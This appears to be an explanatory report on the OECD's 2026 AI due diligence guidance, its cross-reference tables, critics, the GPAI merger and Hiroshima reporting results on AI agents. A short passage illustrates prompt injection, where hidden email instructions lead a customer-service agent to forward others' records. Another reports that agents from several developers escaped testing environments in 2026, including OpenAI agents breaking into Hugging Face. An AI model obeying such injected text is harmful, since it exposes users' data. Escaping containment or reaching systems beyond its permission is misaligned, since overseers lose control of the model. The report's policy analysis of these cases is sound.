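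Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer. It buys labelled images from Company B, whose workers report that viewing graphic pictures has damaged their mental health. B offers them no support. Y neither causes nor contributes to this harm, but is directly linked to it by the purchase. Y is expected to use its influence over B, and to try to gain more if it has too little. It could require counselling for the labellers in its contract, offer B longer contracts in return, agree a plan with deadlines, or join with other buyers. Y should stop buying from B only as a last resort, after considering what would happen to the workers.

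If Y keeps buying and does nothing, it may over time go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. It would then owe the labellers a remedy for its share of the harm, rather than only having to press its supplier to provide one. The OECD doesn't say how long that change takes. A date in the plan that Y agrees with B would at least give the labellers something to cite.

A company's leverage also depends on its size. The OECD concedes that a company may be unable to leave a supplier of chips or general-purpose models because there are so few. In that case, the company should record the problem, keep monitoring it and revisit the decision to stay if circumstances change. The OECD also suggests that companies concentrate on such "control points", the few large firms that many others deal with, and check whether they carry out their own due diligence. This saves a small retailer from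 investigating every firm behind its software, but leaves it dependent on the diligence of a supplier it can't influence much.

### What the cross-reference tables show

Each step begins with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. Together, the six tables cover 20 frameworks, counting each ISO standard separately, even where two share a row, and counting the Council of Europe's AI convention and its assessment method as one framework.

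| Step | Rows | Frameworks | Listed under other steps but missing here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed | 18 | 18 | ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 42005 |
| 2. Identify and assess | 18 | 19 | ISO/IEC 38507 |
| 3. Cease, prevent, mitigate | 17 | 18 | ISO/IEC 38507 and 42005 |
| 4. Track | 15 | 16 | IEEE 7000, Japan's guidelines, ISO/IEC 38507 and 42005 |
| 5. Communicate | 17 | 18 | ISO/IEC 38507 and 42005 |
| 6. Remedy | 7 | 7 | NIST, the EU AI Act, all five ISO standards, IEEE 7000, the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima code, and the Canadian, Japanese and Korean texts |

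The count for step 4 includes a row that is missing its label and reads only "Principles 4". It evidently belongs to the Hiroshima code, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

The sharp drop at the last step suggests that the frameworks agree much more about finding and reducing risks than about repairing harm. Even the seven entries under remedy overstate its coverage, because five cite provisions that the OECD also lists under other steps. For example, the entry for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide cites the guide's section on communicating with stakeholders. Only the entries for the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (Article 12) and the UN Guiding Principles (four principles) cite provisions that appear nowhere else. Both documents cover business conduct in general, so no AI framework in the tables has a provision listed only under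 remedy.

Part of the gap comes from how the OECD sorted the provisions. It put the Council of Europe method's "Access to Remedies" under step 3 and the EU directive's complaints procedure under step 4. The tables also leave out Article 85 of the EU AI Act, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority. For the EU's Digital Services Act, the remedy table cites the article on terms and conditions, although the law has separate articles on handling complaints and settling disputes out of court. A framework missing from the remedy table may still help an injured person, though a right to complain to an authority is much weaker than a duty on the company to remedy the harm.

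The longer tables show that most frameworks deal with the first five subjects somewhere, but they don't prove close agreement either. The OECD says the tables do not establish equivalence, because the scope and nature of what each framework expects may vary. Some entries are also too broad to help a compliance officer much. Under step 1, for example, the entry for Singapore's AI Verify runs from item 1.1.1 to item 9.6.3.

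### A text without a list of risks

Critics' main objection was that the guidance lacks a full account of how AI can harm people. The OECD chose a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the text would not go out of date as understanding of the risks changes. It expects each company to identify the risks that matter in its own circumstances.

OECD Watch, whose members had campaigned for two years for a stronger text, called the failure to identify human and environmental risks a serious gap. It also wanted the OECD to address governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI, but praised the emphasis on involving affected people at every step.

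The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, was harsher. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, published the day the guidance came out, TUAC's general secretary Veronica Nilsson called it "little more than a collection of broadly available information". Unions had wanted concrete recommendations that they could compare with a company's practice. They also regretted that the OECD did not acknowledge the role of collective bargaining in regulating AI at work.

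Some of this criticism goes too far. The Company X scenario describes the use of AI to undermine freedom of association, which TUAC complained the OECD had ignored. One of the practical examples is a plan that lets stakeholders assess and monitor how the company carries out due diligence, though TUAC said the OECD never mentions letting them monitor risks. The OECD also lists some high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. The main complaint still holds, because a few scenarios and a list of uses don't show a warehouse operator which harms to look for or what to do about each.

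The OECD's reason is a good argument against a closed list, but it doesn't justify leaving out examples. In their launch article, Abelson and Bijelic name several well-known risks that are unlikely to become obsolete soon: low pay and psychological distress among data workers, the energy and water that data centres use, models that reproduce private data, and deepfakes.

A more fundamental objection came from the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works across Southeast Asia. In *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco argues that human rights violations should not be classified as risks, because companies will treat them as one more business uncertainty. The statement also criticises the exclusion of hardware supply chains, which leaves out the Congolese miners who dig the cobalt used in electronics. The OECD excluded those supply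 chains because separate guidance covers them. That division is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that this guidance covers the whole value chain.

Linis-Dinco wants binding laws instead and points out that the OECD's wording can be soft. For example, if a company cannot respect human rights in a country, the OECD advises it only to "consider" staying out or withdrawing.

Business commentary has focused on law and markets. The law firm Freshfields discussed the guidance alongside the EU AI Act, the EU due diligence directive and national supply chain laws, which impose binding duties that also apply to some AI risks. For a company subject to those laws, the guidance is probably most useful as preparation. The OECD argues that responsible companies will win customers and raise capital more easily, but offers no measurements to support this.

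Investors, at least, don't seem ready to reward such companies yet. In October 2026, Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues reported in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* that investors still had no common way to assess whether AI companies follow the OECD AI Principles. Many struggled to tell companies that manage their risks well from those that only promise to.

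Academic commentary is still sparse. In *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a blog post from a research centre at NOVA School of Law in Lisbon, Petterson repeats the objections of the unions and OECD Watch but concludes that any company can and should use the guidance, arguing that it fills a gap by addressing the entire value chain. Petterson gives no example of a company that has tried it.

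### The promised online tool

The OECD planned to supply some of the missing detail online. Australia's National Contact Point, a government office that promotes the OECD's business standards, announced that an OECD tool for understanding AI risks and comparing national frameworks with the guidance would launch in mid-2026. The tool is the last item in the expert group's work plan. Abelson and Bijelic promised updates on new frameworks and use cases, and OECD Watch expected models for applying the guidance to specific risks and types of user.

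The tool appears to be late. When Caira and colleagues published their article on the OECD.AI website in October, the site's menu included the Catalogue, a monitor of AI incidents, the Hiroshima reporting framework, an index of countries' progress and a policy toolkit, but no tool for comparing risk frameworks or applying the guidance. The OECD may have put one elsewhere, but no launch announcement had surfaced by early December 2026. For now, companies have the static tables, and critics are still waiting for the use cases.

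### Complaints to National Contact Points

Voluntary guidance can still have consequences. Every government that adheres to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must set up a National Contact Point, where unions, campaign groups and affected people can complain about a company's conduct. The office decides whether a complaint merits further examination, offers mediation, and publishes a statement at the end. It can recommend changes, but it can't fine a company or order it to pay compensation.

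A complaint has to be about the Guidelines themselves, but the OECD says the offices can use the 2026 guidance to inform their decisions. Labellers at Company B, for instance, could cite the Company Y scenario to argue that a buyer should have acted. OECD Watch recommends that civil society groups use the guidance this way.

No decision applying the guidance to an AI system was publicly known by early December 2026. The guidance was less than ten months old, and a complaint often takes a year or more. An older case about surveillance software suggests what to expect. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British office that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. In its 2015 final statement, the office criticised Gamma's lack of human rights safeguards but did not establish that the company had supplied Bahrain. A similar complaint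 today could draw on the Company X scenario, but the complainants would still have to find out who bought the software.

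## 2024 to December 2026: the integration with GPAI and the Hiroshima reporting framework

Anyone preparing such a complaint needs to know how the company manages its AI risks. Since 2025, some companies have described this on an OECD website by answering the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD built at the G7's request. There is little public evidence of how companies put advice on AI risk into practice, and these answers are part of it. While the OECD was building the questionnaire, it agreed to merge its AI experts with those of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which makes it hard to tell what has become of the expert group.

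### One community of experts

The other body was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada, France and other governments launched in 2020 to bring officials and researchers together on practical AI projects. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a new agreement and extended the old one by six months. In March 2024 they decided to join the OECD's own AI work rather than move the secretariat elsewhere.

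At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, the OECD (2024) announced the resulting partnership of 44 countries, which kept the GPAI name. Under the concept note that GPAI (2024) approved in June, all members have equal standing whether or not they belong to the OECD. Part of the appeal was a lower fee for members that didn't already pay into the OECD's budget, who would contribute €20,000 a year compared with €54,000 under the old arrangement.

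GPAI's experts had four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD's Network of Experts, known as ONE AI, had six, including AI Risk and Accountability. The plan was to combine them in a single expert community. Its groups would resume meeting in September 2024 while the Secretariat looked for gaps and duplication. On paper, the merger left the expert group with about as much power as before. The groups' co-chairs may speak in the Plenary, where governments decide by consensus, but they have no say in the decisions. The Secretariat drafts each report in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary approves it.

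It is unclear from the public record whether the group still meets. In November 2025, more than a year after the announcement, the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents* page still carried a notice that the two networks "are forming a new expert community". That page gives a schedule for the incidents group, which meets online every four to five weeks, but the risk group's page has no schedule. In February 2026, the month the due diligence guidance came out, the OECD still described the risk group as developing it. At about the same time, a member's profile on the OECD site listed the group next to the label "Former ONE AI participant".

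In December 2026 the OECD's website still had a heading for AI Risk & Accountability and a "Community of Experts" that advises GPAI, but no new task for the group had become public. The group may have lapsed after finishing the guidance, or it may continue under its old name within the new community. One item in its work plan, the online comparison tool, is still outstanding.

### The code of conduct and the questionnaire

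G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit in Japan, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By December they had a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include assessing and reducing risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, sharing information about incidents, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

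In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was applying the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes a trial of the draft questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including start-ups and firms that audit AI. The OECD launched the final questionnaire in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

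The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations considering taking part, summarises what each section covers. The last column below compares the sections by subject with the OECD's four steps of risk management, because the OECD does not sort them by those steps itself.

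| Section | What organisations report on | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How they classify risks and test systems | Define, assess |
| 2. Risk management and information security | Mitigation, data quality, privacy, cybersecurity | Treat |
| 3. Transparency reporting | Systems' abilities and limits, data sources | Govern |
| 4. Governance and incident management | Policies, staff training, incident records | Govern |
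| 5. Content authentication | Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content | Treat, for one kind of risk |
| 6. Research and investment | Work on safety and on risks to society | None |
| 7. Human and global interests | Social and environmental projects, digital literacy | None |

The first four of the framework's seven sections follow the usual order of risk management fairly closely. None of the seven covers remedy, which is consistent with the code not appearing in the remedy table in the 2026 guidance.

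Almost any organisation that works with AI can report under the Hiroshima framework if it is based in an eligible country. It must develop or deploy "advanced" AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by researchers from the American think tanks the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. But the OECD's definition of advanced AI is close to its definition of AI in general, and the organisations that have reported include a South Korean preparatory school as well as OpenAI. The organisation must also be based in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in another country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. This excludes companies in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

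The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name but does not verify them. It warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

There is no sign that the expert group had a formal part in this work. According to the UK government, a G7 working group oversaw the drafting, with support from the OECD and input from outside experts. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the questionnaire. Most are companies, such as Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and NTT, and the rest include research institutes and the non-profit SaferAI. The expert group is not listed, although some of its members may have contributed through their employers. Its influence is easier to see in the questionnaire's content. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes version 2.0 as aligned with the 2026 guidance,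 which drew on the group's work.

### The first round of reports

By early May 2025 the OECD had published 19 reports, and by May 2026 it had published 25. Its September 2025 paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20, though later OECD pages give that number as 25.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Organisations identify risks by combining measurements with expert judgement, and many use red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers of the most capable models set capability thresholds and must add safeguards if a model passes one. Large technology firms pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and have more advanced evaluations.

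Organisations addressed risks by filtering training data, adjusting models after training, moderating outputs and releasing systems gradually. Watermarks and similar ways of marking AI-generated content were still mostly pilots at larger firms. Several participants found that the exercise had an unexpected benefit, because their technical, legal and executive staff had to work out who was responsible for what.

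These findings describe what companies write in their answers, which are unverified. The answers therefore can't establish the claim in the OECD's (2025) press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure.

Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, ranging from 9 to 60 pages, and were more cautious. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models, so a buyer comparing two suppliers' reports could easily be comparing different things. Most organisations didn't clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out. They described safety tests but seldom gave error rates or other results.

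The questionnaire's wording was partly to blame, since many questions only required an organisation to confirm that it did something. Some of the companies best able to give details instead linked to their own published policies, which they can change at any time. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the assessment's authors now works for Amazon's cloud business. Neither tie seems to have softened the criticism much.

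### Version 2.0 and AI agents

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It keeps the seven sections but combines tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice and read how they do it. The OECD also simplified the form for small firms, put more emphasis on companies that use AI without developing it, and added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

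Before the launch, 57 organisations had promised to take part. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, posted on 23 November, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, so at least 26 of the 57 had yet to submit one. The OECD will use reports received by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis, which gives the remaining organisations an incentive to submit by then.

The most informative results so far are about agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, posted on 1 December, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Of those 26:

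- 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 (62%) explain how they cover agents in risk management over the system's lifecycle.
- 8 (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that the agent can reach.

The low third figure matters because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it is connected to. For example, if a company connects an agent that answers customers' emails to its customer database and lets it send messages, an attacker can email it hidden instructions to forward other people's records. Safety tests of the underlying model alone could easily miss this. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess the whole system without having described it, but one very small firm was able to explain how it checks which tools each agent can reach and what the agent could do without human involvement.

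The tick boxes are an improvement on the first version because they make it easier to compile figures like these, but they don't make the answers easier to verify.

### The developers that stayed out

Meta, Mistral AI and xAI were not among the 25 organisations that had reported by 1 May 2026, though any of them may have joined since. The absence of Meta and Mistral is more striking because both sat on the task force. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of its 17 members had reported.

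*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. None of them had reported in the first round, but the top-ranked company, Anthropic, had. This suggests that careful companies are more likely to volunteer, but does not establish it. The index also rewards transparency, so companies that publish more will tend both to report and to score well, and DeepSeek probably could not have reported because China is outside the eligible countries.

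### Is voluntary reporting worth the effort?

Salesforce, an American business software company that contributed to both versions, argued for the framework in July 2026 in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Its chief ethics officer, Paula Goldman, argues that conflicting national rules are a main obstacle to responsible AI. Countries define risk and transparency differently, and a common reporting language would let a company explain itself once to many audiences. Salesforce has an interest in simpler rules because it sells AI agents to businesses in many countries.

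The argument is strongest for business customers. A bank choosing between two suppliers can read both reports for free and ask about anything missing. The argument is weaker on reducing duplicate work, because a company that has completed the questionnaire must still meet every legal requirement separately. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents version 2.0 and the EU's AI rules as complementary, so a company saves work by reusing facts, much as it does with the four-step outline.

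Companies also have limited enthusiasm for comparison. In the first round, participants strongly opposed ranking the reports because it could penalize honest companies and discourage others from joining. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would probably rank below one that hides it. But unless the reports' quality is compared in some way, a company benefits little more from writing a good report than a vague one.

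In 2026, agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped their testing environments. All of these companies except Meta had reported in the first round. The questionnaire was not designed to prevent such escapes, but completing it evidently does not guarantee that a developer has its agents under control.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, suggests that compulsory reporting with penalties would not be enough by itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Neither the voluntary nor the legal systems require an outsider to check what happened.

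Bogen and colleagues propose milder remedies. Organisations could state which parts of their reports an outsider has audited. Governments and large buyers could count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts, which would at least give companies a reason to report other than goodwill.

### Managing risk without reliable estimates

The escapes also prompted a post on the OECD's site on 4 December 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* In it, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé present a short guide for governments that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The views are the authors' own, not OECD policy.

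They start from the premise that conventional risk assessment needs estimates of a harm's likelihood and severity. Many new AI risks have little history to learn from, the models keep changing, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict what they will do in use. Researchers may know that a model can help with certain cyberattacks, for example, without being able to estimate how many more attacks will follow. Governments that wait for better evidence may act too late.

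The guide therefore recommends that governments make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and staying flexible enough to change course as they learn more.

These recommendations don't build on the OECD's four-step framework, but they expose a difficulty in it. The framework ties treatment partly to likelihood, which is hard to apply when experts disagree about the likelihood. If an agent could cause €100 million of damage, and estimates of the probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss ranges from €10,000 to €1 million. A proportionate response could then range from writing a memo to creating a new department. Restricting what the agent can reach would reduce the damage at either probability, so a company can justify it before the experts agree. The framework's "treat" step allows such measures, but it gives a company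 little help in deciding how much to spend on them when the estimates are this far apart.
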